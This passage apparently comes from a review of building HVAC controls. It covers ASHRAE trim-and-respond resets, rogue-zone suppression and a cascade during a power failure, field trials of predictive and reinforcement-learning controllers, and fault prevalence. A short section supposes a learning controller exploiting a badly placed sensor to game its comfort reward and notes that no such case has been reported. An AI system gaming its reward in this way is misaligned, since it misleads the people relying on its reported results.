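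The guideline also gives each zone an "importance multiplier", which an operator can set to zero so that the system ignores that zone's requests. To help operators find rogue zones, the system calculates the percentage of each zone's running hours in which it has an active request. According to ASHRAE, the system raises an alarm if this percentage stays above 70% for an hour and the zone has run for more than 40 hours since the count began.

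This alarm can be slow because its count restarts only after 400 hours of running time. If a valve starts leaking after 200 hours without requests, the percentage can reach only 50% before the restart, and the alarm then needs another 40 hours. In an office that runs 12 hours a day on weekdays, the total delay of 240 hours is four weeks. Even then, the room's requests continue to count until someone acts on the alarm.

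### Requests from rooms that need nothing

A rogue zone usually has a fault, but the guideline's own logic could also produce false requests in a building without faults. ASHRAE's example is a morning warm-up, when the air handling unit's target supply temperature is 95°F. The logic gave each terminal unit with a reheat coil the same target for the air it delivered, whether or not its room was cold.

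The hot water valve stayed shut in a room that was already comfortable. But the air leaving the terminal unit was more than 30°F below target, so the old logic registered a serious shortage of heat and sent three requests for hotter water. Twenty such rooms would have sent 60 requests, enough to keep the hot water at its maximum temperature while all 20 valves were shut.

All the sensors and valves in this example work properly. The error was to treat a gap between two temperatures as evidence of need. ASHRAE's correction requires the valve to be more than 95% open before the room can send any requests, and adds a similar condition to requests for colder air. This removes the false requests during warm-up but does not help with the leaking office, where the cooling command really is at its limit.

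A later update lets room humidity sensors generate requests, because a colder cooling coil removes more moisture from the air. ASHRAE (2024) warns that a faulty humidity sensor can easily create a rogue zone that locks the temperature reset. It therefore recommends humidity limits only for the rooms where they are essential. Giving those rooms extra weight would get them a quicker response but also make rogue zones more likely.

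### The Glendale hospital

*Safe Enough for the Cath Lab*, a 2026 conference paper by Casillas, House and colleagues, describes the reset at the Glendale hospital. Three air handling units in its West Tower share one supply air setpoint and feed a shared duct system that serves 146 zones day and night. The zones include cardiac catheterisation laboratories, where doctors thread thin tubes into the heart. These rooms must meet humidity requirements.

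The terminal units are constant-volume, so they deliver roughly the same airflow all the time. A room that needs less cooling has to reheat the air instead of taking less of it, so unnecessarily cold supply air is particularly wasteful.

The hospital already had its own reset, which adjusted the setpoint according to the humidity of the return air, but the setpoint stayed at its minimum of 55°F for long periods. Casillas and colleagues show the week of 13 April 2025 as an example. The air temperature was often far from the setpoint, partly because a single command controlled the chilled water valves of all three units.

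In early June 2025, the engineering company ENFRA replaced this with a modified version of trim and respond. The logic runs in ENFRA's diagnostic software, which sends a new setpoint to the existing building automation system. It differs from the guideline in several ways:

| | Guideline 36 starting values | Glendale |
|---|---|---|
| Requests ignored | 10% of zones, or 15 out of 146 | 7, with a deadband of 1 on either side |
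| Setpoint rises | 0.2°F every 2 minutes, with 15 requests or fewer | 0.2°F every 7 minutes, with fewer than 6 requests |
| Setpoint stays the same | Only at its limits | With 6, 7 or 8 requests |
| Setpoint falls | 0.3°F per excess request, up to 1°F, every 2 minutes | 0.3°F every 6 minutes, with more than 8 requests |

The setpoint can vary between 52°F and 60°F. If there are more than eight requests, it falls from 58°F to 52°F in 20 six-minute steps, or two hours. Rising back to 58°F takes three and a half hours. With the guideline's values, heavy demand could lower the setpoint by the same 6°F in 12 minutes.

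The deadband is meant to stop the setpoint from changing constantly, but it also means that fewer rogue zones are enough to do harm. If faults make six rooms send requests all the time, the total never drops below six and the setpoint can never rise. Whenever three other rooms need cooling, the total reaches nine and the setpoint falls. Over a few warm afternoons it would fall to 52°F and stay there. Without the deadband, the six constant requests would be within the seven that the rule ignores, and the setpoint could recover.

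At Glendale, a setpoint stuck at the new minimum would also be worse than the old control in one respect, because that minimum is 3°F colder than the old one.

If the relative humidity in any of three catheterisation zones exceeds 58.5%, that zone sends nine requests and keeps sending them until the humidity falls below 57.5%. Nine requests are just enough to lower the setpoint even if no other room needs cooling. The guideline instead handles humidity in a separate calculation that only limits how warm the supply air can be.

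This gives the three zones the protection they need, but one humidity sensor stuck at 60% could lower the setpoint from 60°F to 52°F in under three hours. Casillas and colleagues point out that using only three such zones reduces the risk. This seems a reasonable compromise for a hospital, provided someone checks those three sensors regularly.

### Three rules for ignoring a room

ENFRA's software also suppresses rogue zones by removing their requests from the total. An earlier paper by Lin and colleagues describes two ways to do this. The software can set the zone's importance multiplier to zero, or it can increase the number of ignored requests by the number that the zone is sending. Pritoni and colleagues tried suppression in two Berkeley buildings and reported no complaints from occupants.

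At Glendale, the software labels a zone as rogue if it breaks any of these rules for long enough:

- **Too much air.** The airflow is above 50 cubic feet a minute and at least 20% above its setpoint for two hours.
- **A leaking reheat valve.** For one hour, the airflow is above 75 cubic feet a minute and the air leaving the terminal unit is at least 5°F warmer than the supply air, although the controller has commanded the heating valve shut.
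- **A very low setpoint.** The room's temperature setpoint is 67°F or lower for one hour.

The label disappears as soon as the zone stops breaking the rule, even for a moment. The software also labels zones that send no requests, so staff can repair a leaking valve before anyone in the room becomes uncomfortable.

In the first weeks, the setpoint rule labelled 51 of the 146 terminal units as rogue, many of them for hundreds of hours. The rule used ENFRA's normal threshold of 70°F, but the hospital deliberately keeps several of its spaces near 68°F, so the software was treating ordinary hospital practice as a fault.

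Ignoring a third of the terminal units would probably have pushed the setpoint too high. Casillas and colleagues expected this to cause complaints and perhaps lead the hospital to abandon the reset. In late June the team began lowering the threshold to 67°F, and the number of units breaking the rule fell to seven. From August to December, only two units broke it intermittently and four others broke it once each.

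Most of the remaining rogue zones had leaking reheat valves. A few had received too much air for a very long time because someone had overridden their dampers. Some low setpoints remained because the rooms needed them.

The leak rule could fail in a similar way in a different building. At Lucht's museum, poor ducts, not leaking valves, warmed the air by 9°F on its way to one office. A sensor at the end of that duct would have shown air more than 5°F above the supply temperature, so the rule would have reported a leaking valve and ignored an office that really needed colder air.

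The setpoint rule has another weakness if occupants can adjust their own thermostats. A person in a hot room may turn the thermostat down to 66°F, hoping for more cooling. After an hour, the software would start ignoring the room.

### The results from October 2025

By the week of 12 October, the setpoint was moving across its whole range from 52°F to 60°F, rather than staying at one end. The chilled water valves were less open when the setpoint was high, which suggests the units used less chilled water at those times.

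Casillas and colleagues report that on 13 October, high humidity in the catheterisation zones lowered the setpoint from about 58°F to just under 55°F between 2 and 3 AM. It stayed there until 8:30 AM, when requests dropped to five, and the setpoint then rose until 11 AM. Requests reached nine shortly after 1 PM, and the setpoint fell to 52°F by about 3:30 PM. It did not begin to rise again until after 11 PM.

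Given these times, a rise of 0.2°F every seven minutes would have brought the setpoint to about 59°F by 11 AM. Its average over the day would have been roughly 55°F, the temperature at which the old control had often been stuck.

The new control therefore supplied air that was no warmer overall on that day, but was colder when more rooms needed cooling and warmer when fewer did. This still improves comfort and may well save energy. But other days may have been quite different, and the paper gives no measured energy use for the hospital before and after the change. The October results show that the reset was no longer stuck, but they are weaker evidence that it saved energy.

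### The power failure on 22 August

The team also installed a reset for duct pressure on a large air handling unit serving more than 50 zones at another site. Casillas and colleagues do not name the building, but a medical centre in Tucson, Arizona, with 54 zones fits the description best. The software there used an additional rule called "Inadequate VAV Airflow", which labelled a zone as rogue if it received too little air for too long. (VAV stands for variable air volume, a system in which the airflow to each room can change.)

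The rule makes sense for a single room. If one terminal unit is short of air while its neighbours have plenty, the likely cause is a jammed damper or a blocked duct. Raising the pressure for the whole building would waste energy without solving the problem.

On 22 August 2025 the building lost power. The air handling unit restarted fairly quickly, but the chillers did not recover for several hours. As the rooms warmed, all the terminal units gradually opened their dampers fully. Together they needed more air than the air handling unit could deliver, so many of them could not reach their airflow setpoints.

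The software treated this shortage as a series of faults in individual rooms. As each room reached the rule's time limit, the software removed that room's requests for more pressure. With fewer requests left, the reset lowered the pressure setpoint, which reduced the airflow to the remaining rooms. More of them then fell short and became "rogue". More than 30 terminal units broke the rule during a short period around midday.

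The settings at this site are not public, but ASHRAE's example values illustrate how such a cascade could unfold. Suppose 36 of 54 rooms are short of air, each sends one request, and the reset ignores five. The 36 requests far exceed the five ignored, so the pressure setpoint rises to its maximum of 370 pascals. Once the software has suppressed the requests from 31 rooms, only five are left, and the setpoint begins to fall by 10 pascals every two minutes. If nobody intervenes and no more requests get through, the setpoint reaches its minimum of 37 pascals after 68 minutes, even though the rooms still need air.

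Normally, a shortage of air leads to more requests, which raise the pressure and reduce the shortage. The suppression rule turned this stabilising feedback loop into a self-reinforcing one, because a long enough shortage led to fewer requests, which lowered the pressure and made the shortage worse.

The team stopped the cascade by intervening manually. The paper does not explain how they noticed the problem, though the power failure may have helped, since people were probably already watching the system. The paper also does not report how warm the rooms became, how long the low airflow lasted, or whether patients or staff were affected. The rooms would have been uncomfortable without the chillers anyway, so suppression caused only part of the discomfort.

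Afterwards, the team kept the other rules but removed the airflow rule from all its installations until it could revise the code, partly because the same thing could happen without a power failure. A pressure reset deliberately lowers the pressure until some rooms begin to run short of air. If the airflow rule is too sensitive, it will label those rooms as rogue, and the pressure will fall further.

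Casillas and colleagues suggest limiting how many zones the software can suppress at once. In the example with 36 requests, a limit of five would leave 31 in force, and the pressure would stay high. A limit would also have reduced the effect of the 51 labels at Glendale in June. This is probably the most useful of the proposed safeguards because it doesn't require anyone to predict the next unusual event. If dozens of rooms start to look faulty within an hour, a shared cause is much more likely than separate faults.

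### Whether suppression created a second proxy

Requests are already a proxy, and faulty rooms distort them, so the team added another measurement, the rogue label, to decide which requests to trust. The label is also a proxy, in this case for whether a request comes from a fault rather than a real need. It did not always match the actual cause, first at Glendale, where it flagged rooms that staff kept cool on purpose, and later during the power failure.

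The airflow rule was especially risky because it used the same evidence as the requests themselves. Under Guideline 36, a room sends three requests, the maximum, when its damper is fully open and it gets less than half its proper airflow. The airflow rule ignored a room completely if its shortage of air lasted. Nearly the same reading could therefore lead to either response, and that reading alone could not show which was right.

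The reset could also cause the condition the rule was meant to detect, since low pressure reduces airflow in every room. The other rules are safer in this respect because lowering the duct pressure does not change a room's temperature setpoint or make a reheat valve leak, although slow-moving air may warm slightly more in the ducts.

This event is limited evidence about proxies. The software followed fixed rules that people had written, and two of them interacted badly. It did not compare actions and discover that ignoring rooms would save energy. Even so, the controller moved towards its energy-saving setting because it had stopped counting the people it was supposed to serve.

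Suppression also changes whom a fault affects. Without it, a leaking reheat valve in one room may waste energy throughout the building, but that room may get colder air that partly offsets the leak. With suppression, the building saves energy but the room may stay too warm. Casillas and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because a complaint may get the valve repaired when an alarm about wasted energy would not. That is plausible, but it is a poor arrangement for a patient who cannot easily complain. Casillas and colleagues also recommend that every suppression trigger an alarm to the maintenance staff.

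### Savings from 17 projects

Projects that include these resets often save energy, despite the risk of rogue zones and cascades. Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues (2026), in *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, collected results from 17 projects that introduced Guideline 36 sequences by reprogramming existing controls. The projects saved a median of 18% of the energy used for heating, cooling and fans, with a range of 2% to 49%. Fifteen used the duct pressure reset and 12 used the supply air temperature reset. Three also improved the use of outdoor air for cooling.

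Most of these buildings were offices. The study does not report how many had rogue zones or used suppression. But buildings with no faulty rooms are rare, so the results suggest that resets can usually save a worthwhile amount of energy despite some faults. The project that saved only 2% might have had a pinned setpoint, or it might have been efficient already.

The median is uncertain, partly because the companies and teams that carried out the projects supplied the savings figures, and Deshpande and colleagues did not check them independently. The researchers found many of the projects by contacting the industry, and companies may be more willing to share successes. Most of the data came from California, and too few projects used each combination of sequences to compare the combinations reliably.

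The projects also measured different things. Some metered individual pieces of equipment, while others had only whole-building utility bills and estimated the share used for heating and cooling. Five sites measured only the fans' electricity use, so their savings appear to be percentages of fan energy rather than of all heating, cooling and fan energy. When a boiler's efficiency was unknown, the researchers assumed 80%, far more than the boilers in the Bay Area office achieved.

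A simulation also gives grounds for optimism. In *A holistic fault impact analysis of the high-performance sequences of operation*, Lu, Fu and colleagues added many faults to a model of a medium-sized office building. The high-performance control sequences performed well in about 90% of the fault scenarios, judged by cost, energy use, comfort, ventilation and other measures. The researchers chose which scenarios to simulate, however, so the result does not mean that 90% of faults in real buildings are harmless.

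Even a reset that receives only genuine requests may not find the cheapest setpoint, because a high supply air temperature is only a proxy for a low energy bill. Warmer supply air saves cooling and reheat energy, but rooms that need cooling then need more air. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so 10% more air takes about 33% more power. When outdoor air is cold enough to do the cooling, supplying colder air may add very little to the energy bill.

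*Evaluation of a cost-responsive supply air temperature reset strategy* (Raftery, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested an alternative in a seven-storey office building. Every five minutes, a program estimated the cost of fan power, cooling and reheat at the current setpoint and at slightly higher and lower ones, then chose the cheapest. If too many rooms sent cooling requests, it went back to trim and respond. For six months, the researchers randomly assigned days to this method or the standard one. They found that the new method reduced energy costs for heating, cooling and fans by about 29%, after adjusting for a typical year's weather and office hours.

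The comparison is strong because both methods ran in the same building under random assignment, but it covers only one building. The cost estimate also left out the energy needed to remove moisture, which matters much more in a humid climate. The saving from reduced airflow would not apply at Glendale, where the terminal units deliver a constant volume of air. There, a warmer setpoint is a more reliable sign of lower energy use.

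Both the standard reset and the cost-based one depend on accurate readings from the rooms and the air handling unit. Deshpande and colleagues warn that widespread, uncorrected sensor drift will undermine the savings. They recommend checking every building for faults before introducing the sequences, because some faults could prevent the sequences from working at all and others matter only when many rooms have them. One room sensor that reads 3°F too high adds a few false requests, which the reset can ignore, but the same error in 20 rooms could hold the supply air at its coldest setting all summer.

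## Learning and predictive controllers tried in real buildings

The cost-based reset that Raftery, Li and colleagues tested chooses among only a few setpoints. Model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) search much more widely. MPC plans hours ahead with a mathematical model of the building, while RL improves by trial and error.

An MPC program for a house might read the indoor temperature and download a weather forecast every hour. It then predicts temperature and power use over the next 24 hours under different heating plans, and picks the plan with the lowest total cost. It carries out only the first hour of that plan, then starts again with new readings.

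The model can be simple. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, described a whole house with one equation for the indoor temperature T:

C · dT/dt = (T_mass − T) / R_mass + (T_outdoor − T) / R_outdoor + heating + other heat gains

C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The two R values measure how strongly the building resists heat flow from its heavy parts and from outdoors. The other gains come from sunlight, people and appliances.

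Reinforcement learning does not need such a model in principle, but researchers usually train the program in a simulator first because an untrained one could damage equipment or take a very long time to learn (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*).

The two methods overlap. The learning controller that Mulayim and colleagues tested also planned 24 hours ahead with the equation above. It differed from their MPC controller mainly in that it kept revising its model and its cost formula during the trial.

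### The price of half a degree

Someone has to tell either kind of controller how much discomfort a given energy saving is worth. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, use a version of the usual reward with a single weight, ω:

reward = −ω × a × power − (1 − ω) × b × degrees outside the comfort band, summed over the rooms

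The comfort band here is 20°C to 26°C (68°F to 79°F). The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the constants a and b put watts and degrees on a common scale.

For illustration, let a be 0.0001 per watt and b be 1 per degree, with equal weights (ω = 0.5). Suppose the program can save 5,000 watts by letting one room warm to 26.5°C. The saving adds 0.5 × 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.25 to the reward, and the half-degree breach subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The program breaks even, and it would gain from any smaller breach that saved as much power. Changing the weight changes the bargain:

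| Weight on energy (ω) | Breach that a 5,000-watt saving pays for |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06°C |
| 0.5 | 0.5°C |
| 0.9 | 4.5°C |

Whoever set ω decided how readily the controller would leave the comfort band, though the occupants may have chosen the band itself. The formula also does not account for how many people are in each room. Because it adds up the degrees, one room 4°C too warm counts the same as eight rooms each half a degree too warm.

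### Savings in the field

Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on learning and predictive controllers, but only about 4% reported field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 field papers covering 206 tests, 154 in commercial buildings and 52 in homes. Most used MPC. Only 11 of the commercial papers and three of the residential ones tested RL.

In the earliest field test in the review, researchers ran MPC for four days in 2005 in eight office rooms at a test facility in Ankeny, Iowa. The simulated cost savings were 17% to 27%, but the savings in the experiment were negligible. Later tests ran longer. Jung (2026), in *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, cites an RL program that controlled a conference room's airflow for three weeks and an MPC program that ran an office's system for two months. Khabbazi and colleagues describe a seven-month MPC trial in a Swiss office building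 that saved energy and improved comfort but was expensive to set up.

Khabbazi and colleagues considered only 53 of the 206 field tests reliable, and 71% of the papers used methods that could make their savings figures unreliable. Across those 53 tests, energy savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight. Cost savings averaged 16% and 13%, respectively.

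Three practices seemed to inflate the results. First, some researchers compared the real building under the new controller with a simulation of it under the old one. The errors in such models are often as large as the 10% to 20% savings being measured, and researchers who tune a model by hand can unintentionally favour their own controller.

Other tests controlled only part of a building. In commercial buildings, these reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for tests of whole buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that heat flow between rooms explains the difference. If a program lets one office cool down overnight, heat flows in from the neighbouring offices, whose heating then uses more energy. The reported saving covers only the first office and leaves out the extra heating in the others. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*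 (2026) addresses the same problem.

Short tests have a similar weakness. A program that runs for three days can take heat out of warm walls and floors and leave them cold for the old controller to reheat. In homes, the average reported cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

These tests used the metered energy of one office or one weekend as a proxy for the building's energy use. A controller could therefore score well by shifting some energy use to rooms or times the researchers were not measuring. This can happen even when the sensors work, the reward is well written, and the controller has no representation of the room next door.

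Some tests in real buildings went badly. In one project with nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, tests of 2 to 24 days had results ranging from 91% less energy use to 30% more. Only 9% of the papers in the review gave confidence intervals for their savings, so readers often cannot tell whether the savings came from the controller or from mild weather.

These controllers also require a lot of labour. One commercial MPC project took an estimated 239 person-days, including 79 to develop the model and integrate it with the building. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 13 of the 104 papers reported the labour required or discussed related problems. They did not average the comfort results, so evidence about how these controllers affect occupants has to come from individual trials.

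### A winter month in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues provide unusually full evidence on comfort. They tested an MPC controller and an RL controller for about a month each in the same occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The detached 1920s house has 208 square metres (about 2,200 square feet) of floor space, an electric heat pump and a less efficient electric backup heater.

Both controllers sent a new setpoint to the thermostat every hour. The occupants wanted 18°C (64°F) from midnight to 6 AM and 20°C (68°F) for the rest of the day. A fixed rule prevented either controller from choosing a setpoint below 17°C.

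The researchers compared 23 usable days under each controller with 65 days of ordinary thermostat control, adjusting for the weather:

| | Ordinary control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

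The RL controller appears to have saved more than the MPC controller only before adjusting for the cooler rooms. The adjustment removes over half of the RL controller's saving and more than a third of the MPC controller's. The difference between the two was not statistically significant before or after the adjustment. The intervals are also wide, and the 20.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 38.4%. The RL trial took place two winters after the others, so the household's habits may have changed in the meantime.

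The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the RL trial. The first complaint came on the second day, when the house was too cold. In response, the program gave more importance to temperature. The other two came in mid-February, when someone was still cold even though the program was meeting its comfort target. The setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, which the occupants had said they wanted at that hour.

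### A reward the controller did not follow

The house was probably cool for some reason other than the reward undervaluing comfort, although Mulayim and colleagues attribute the low temperatures on cold days to the discomfort weight. The reward charged $3 an hour for each degree of deviation and 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, so one degree of discomfort cost as much as using 20 kilowatts of power.

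Keeping this house one degree warmer takes only about 4.7 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly 200 watts on average. The reward also included a penalty for peak power, but even starting the backup heater would not have closed a hundredfold gap. A program that maximised this reward would have kept the house very close to 20°C.

The program did not maximise its official score, because it planned with a second, simpler objective. It had learned the weights in that objective by imitating the old thermostat control, and it then adjusted them step by step to raise the official score. The weight on temperature started close to zero, rose quickly on the first day and then slowly, and was still rising when the trial ended. The discomfort seems to have arisen because the controller optimised its official score poorly rather than too well.

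The MPC controller used its discomfort weight directly, but that weight depended partly on two factors that the researchers had tuned by hand. Every 12 hours the program searched for the lowest weight that would keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%, then multiplied it by 1.1 in the daytime and 0.2 at night. The low night factor let the house start warming before 6 AM without a large penalty for being above 18°C.

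### Sensors, lost commands and repairs

Another problem in the house was that the controllers used a temperature sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its target first and stopped the heating early. The house then used less energy than the RL program had planned, and the program learned from misleading data about the effects of its commands.

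Some of what the program learned was physically impossible, such as that sunshine cools the house. The weight on heat pump power in its cost formula also fell to zero, and the researchers could not clearly explain why. They think the mismatched sensors and the lack of variety in the data both contributed. The program still worked well enough to save energy, probably because the model's simple physical structure limited the damage.

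Failures of the network connection or the measuring equipment interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each interruption took a student between half a day and two days to fix. Lost commands are a bigger problem for a learning controller than for a fixed one. If the controller sends a setpoint of 20°C, the network drops the command and the log records it as carried out, the controller will learn the wrong effect of 20°C. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

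Installing the same controllers in another house would take an estimated nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. One engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years. A household is therefore unlikely to pay an engineer to keep checking whether the controller's comfort score still matches the occupants' comfort.

### Comfort as a penalty or a limit, in simulation

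Controllers in field trials often treat comfort as a penalty to trade against energy use, although a strict limit would seem to avoid the problem of a badly chosen weight. According to Khabbazi and colleagues, many MPC programs penalise uncomfortable indoor temperatures because a strict limit can leave the program with no permissible plan, for example when a house starts the day too cold. Most RL methods cannot easily handle limits, so researchers usually add penalties to the reward.

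*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a detailed simulation of a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. It tested one MPC method and two RL methods, SAC and DDPG. Each method ran with twelve penalty weights and in a version meant to enforce the comfort band as a limit.

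The penalty version minimises energy use plus a weight, w, times the number of degrees outside the band. For this house, a weight of 1 penalises each degree outside the band as much as using about 4,000 watts. The study used weights from 0.02 to 2, or about 80 to 8,000 watts per degree.

At the lowest weights, leaving the heating off gave the best score. The house was then outside the comfort band by an average of about 7°C over two weeks, a total of 2,390 degree-hours (one degree-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour). The controllers were optimising the formula correctly, but the formula penalised a cold house too lightly. The MPC controller began to heat only when the weight reached somewhere between 280 and 430 watts per degree.

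With the highest weight in the range, all three methods did much better than an ordinary PI controller, which could not see ahead and so did not warm the house before people needed it. These are averages over three two-week periods:

| Controller | Energy (kWh per square metre) | Degree-hours outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PI control | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
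| SAC, penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, penalty | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The versions with a limit used 7% more energy in MPC and about 30% more in RL. None of them kept the house inside the band all the time, which was impossible because a test could begin with the house outside the band and the house had no cooling. The limit was therefore a penalty with a very large weight, 1,000 in MPC and up to 100 in RL. The RL programs raised the weight for as long as they predicted any breach, and it reached the maximum of 100 in every run. The researchers had set that maximum, so they still indirectly chose the weight.

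Avoiding the last few degree-hours of discomfort took by far the most energy. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour took between about 0.1 and 0.6 kilowatt-hours. Moving from the largest penalty to the strict limit took about 13 kilowatt-hours per degree-hour avoided in MPC, and 25 and 75 in the two RL methods. An owner might reasonably decide that this is too much energy, so a strict limit is not necessarily closer to what people want.

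The weight affected energy use much more than the method did. With the largest penalty, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use. Yet researchers seem to choose weights casually. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. They also mention an approach in which the user sets a budget of degree-hours and the controller adjusts to stay within it. Shi and Jones tested this approach in the field in 2026. An owner can understand a budget more easily than a weight, but someone still has to decide whose discomfort counts toward it.

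The simulation gave the controllers perfect weather forecasts and covered only one house, so the percentages may not carry over to real buildings. The simulation is stronger evidence that the weight matters than of how much it matters in a particular building.

Another simulation shows how an overall score can hide poor comfort in one zone. Ziadi and colleagues modelled eight small houses in Morocco as eight zones sharing an outdoor cooling and heating unit. Their SAC program used 27.6% less energy than a rule-based controller and reduced the share of time when at least one zone was outside the comfort band from 46.6% to 37.8%. But the most crowded zone accumulated 10,713 degree-hours of discomfort over the year, equivalent to an average of 1.2°C outside the band, compared with 4,513 degree-hours in the median zone.

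PPO, another RL method, saved only 2.4% but cut the share of time with a breach to 15.4%. When the researchers retrained it with 99% of the weight on comfort, every simulated zone stayed within the band all year.

### What researchers measure instead of comfort

Air temperature is the usual stand-in for comfort, because buildings already have the sensors. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that fuller comfort models also include humidity and air movement, but their test site lacked instruments to measure them. Mulayim and colleagues calculated the share of dissatisfied people, but they had to assume fixed values for clothing and activity, so in their trial the result depended only on indoor temperature. The survey was the only comfort measure that the temperature readings did not determine.

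Some designs leave room temperature out of the controller's score. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) describes an RL controller for a three-storey building at Vanderbilt University with offices, classrooms and a gymnasium. Every half hour the controller chose the temperature of the air leaving the central air handling unit, and separate units in the rooms then warmed or cooled the air further.

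The comfort score depended on the gap, Δ, between this supply air setpoint and the average temperature that occupants had chosen for their rooms:

comfort score = 1 / (Δ + 1) if Δ is 10°F or less, and −Δ otherwise

A perfect match scores 1, a gap of 1°F scores 0.5 and a gap of 11°F scores −11. The program's comfort score depended on its own command. If the occupants had chosen 72°F on average, a supply air setpoint of 72°F scored 1, even if a classroom was at 80°F.

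This proxy made some sense because the units in the rooms were supposed to do the rest of the heating and cooling. It would work badly in a building that relies on cold supply air. At Lucht's museum, where some offices needed supply air at 51°F, a program with this reward would have earned a full comfort score by overheating them.

The controller in the 2020 paper ran only in simulation. Naug and colleagues used 20 months of records from the real building to train neural networks that predicted its energy use. The RL program practised on those predictions, and the researchers tested it against a further week of records at a time. The design includes a step for deployment, but the reported savings are all predictions. (Khabbazi and colleagues thank Naug for information about field demonstrations, so a related controller may have run in a building elsewhere.)

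In the simulation, a version that the researchers retrained every week saved about 13% of cooling energy and 7% of heating energy on average. A version without retraining saved just as much cooling energy but used 55% more heating energy. It had learned in warm weather, and when October turned cold it kept the supply air too cool, so the units in the rooms had to supply more heat. Its total saving was about a tenth of the retrained version's.

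Regular retraining could also hide faults, because a program that learns from each week's data will gradually treat a leaking valve or a biased sensor as part of the building's normal behaviour.

### The missing case of an exploited sensor

A learning program could in principle find and exploit an error in its own measurements. For example, if its comfort score comes from an hourly reading of a temperature sensor right beside an air vent, the program might learn that a short burst of warm air just before each reading earns the top score and costs less than heating the room.

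Neither Khabbazi and colleagues' discussion of field trials nor Mulayim and colleagues' account describes a case like this, or one in which a learned controller exploited a flaw in its reward. The Indiana house comes closest because its sensors disagreed. But the disagreement gave the program a wrong model of the house, and nothing in the results suggests that the program chose actions to exploit the disagreement.

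This absence is weak evidence that such exploitation does not happen. There have been few opportunities to see it, because published tests of RL in homes added up to only 43 days before the Indiana trial. Many field controllers can only adjust a setpoint within a safe range, which leaves them less to exploit than a program with direct control of the valves and fans. An exploit would also look like a success in the usual results, with low energy use and a good comfort score. To notice it, researchers would need a measure outside the reward, such as the Indiana survey or a second thermometer across the room.

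Naug and colleagues did anticipate a related problem in simulation. A program that trains on a learned model of a building may choose unusual actions for which the model wrongly predicts savings. They therefore scored their program against the building's existing controller and discouraged actions far from that controller's, although they expected to lose some real savings by doing so.

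## How common the faults are and how long they last

Most of the faults described so far were found one building at a time, usually because an engineer had a reason to look. These cases show how a fault works but not how many buildings have one, and for a long time nobody had good figures. Kim, Trenbath and colleagues (2021), in *Research challenges and directions in HVAC fault prevalence*, found 26 studies with some information on how often faults occur, but none defined exactly what was being counted.

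Many of those studies covered small packaged air conditioners. In one from 1992, 18 of 25 units leaked refrigerant, and in a later California study, 57% of 13,258 units held the wrong amount. These figures don't help estimate how many air handling units have leaking valves or biased sensors.

Kim and colleagues separate two quantities that people often confuse. Prevalence is the share of machines that have a fault at a given time, and incidence is how often new faults occur. If faults appear and disappear at a steady rate, the two are related by a simple formula:

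prevalence = incidence × average duration

Suppose 10 of every 100 dampers jam each year. If each one stays jammed for two years, about 20 are jammed at any time. If someone repairs each one within a month, fewer than one is jammed on average. A high prevalence of faults can therefore mean that equipment breaks often, that people leave it broken, or both.

### Eighteen million fault-days

*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of the question. Six providers of fault detection software and one large building owner, the US General Services Administration (GSA), supplied records on 3,660 AHUs and 53,865 terminal units. 90% of the buildings had at least a year of data.

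Each provider had its own names for faults, and some let customers invent more. One set of records contained 1,105 names. The researchers mapped 1,563 names by hand to 182 standard ones. A standard name has four parts: the type of machine, the location in it, the component or measurement, and what is wrong. One such name describes an AHU whose supply air temperature sensor is frozen, meaning its reading has stopped changing. For most results the researchers dropped the last part, which left 69 kinds of AHU fault and 20 kinds of terminal unit fault.

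They also converted every record to a common unit, the fault-day, which is one kind of fault on one machine on one date. A fault that lasted an hour counts the same as one that lasted all day. *What to Expect When You're Expecting Fault Detection & Diagnostics (FDD)* (Crowe, 2022) gives the total as 17,939,843, including faults in rooftop units that the 2023 results leave out.

Crowe and colleagues used two main measures. One is the percentage of machines on which the software reported a given fault at least once. The other is how much of the time it reported the fault:

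percent time faulted = 100 × days with the fault reported / days monitored

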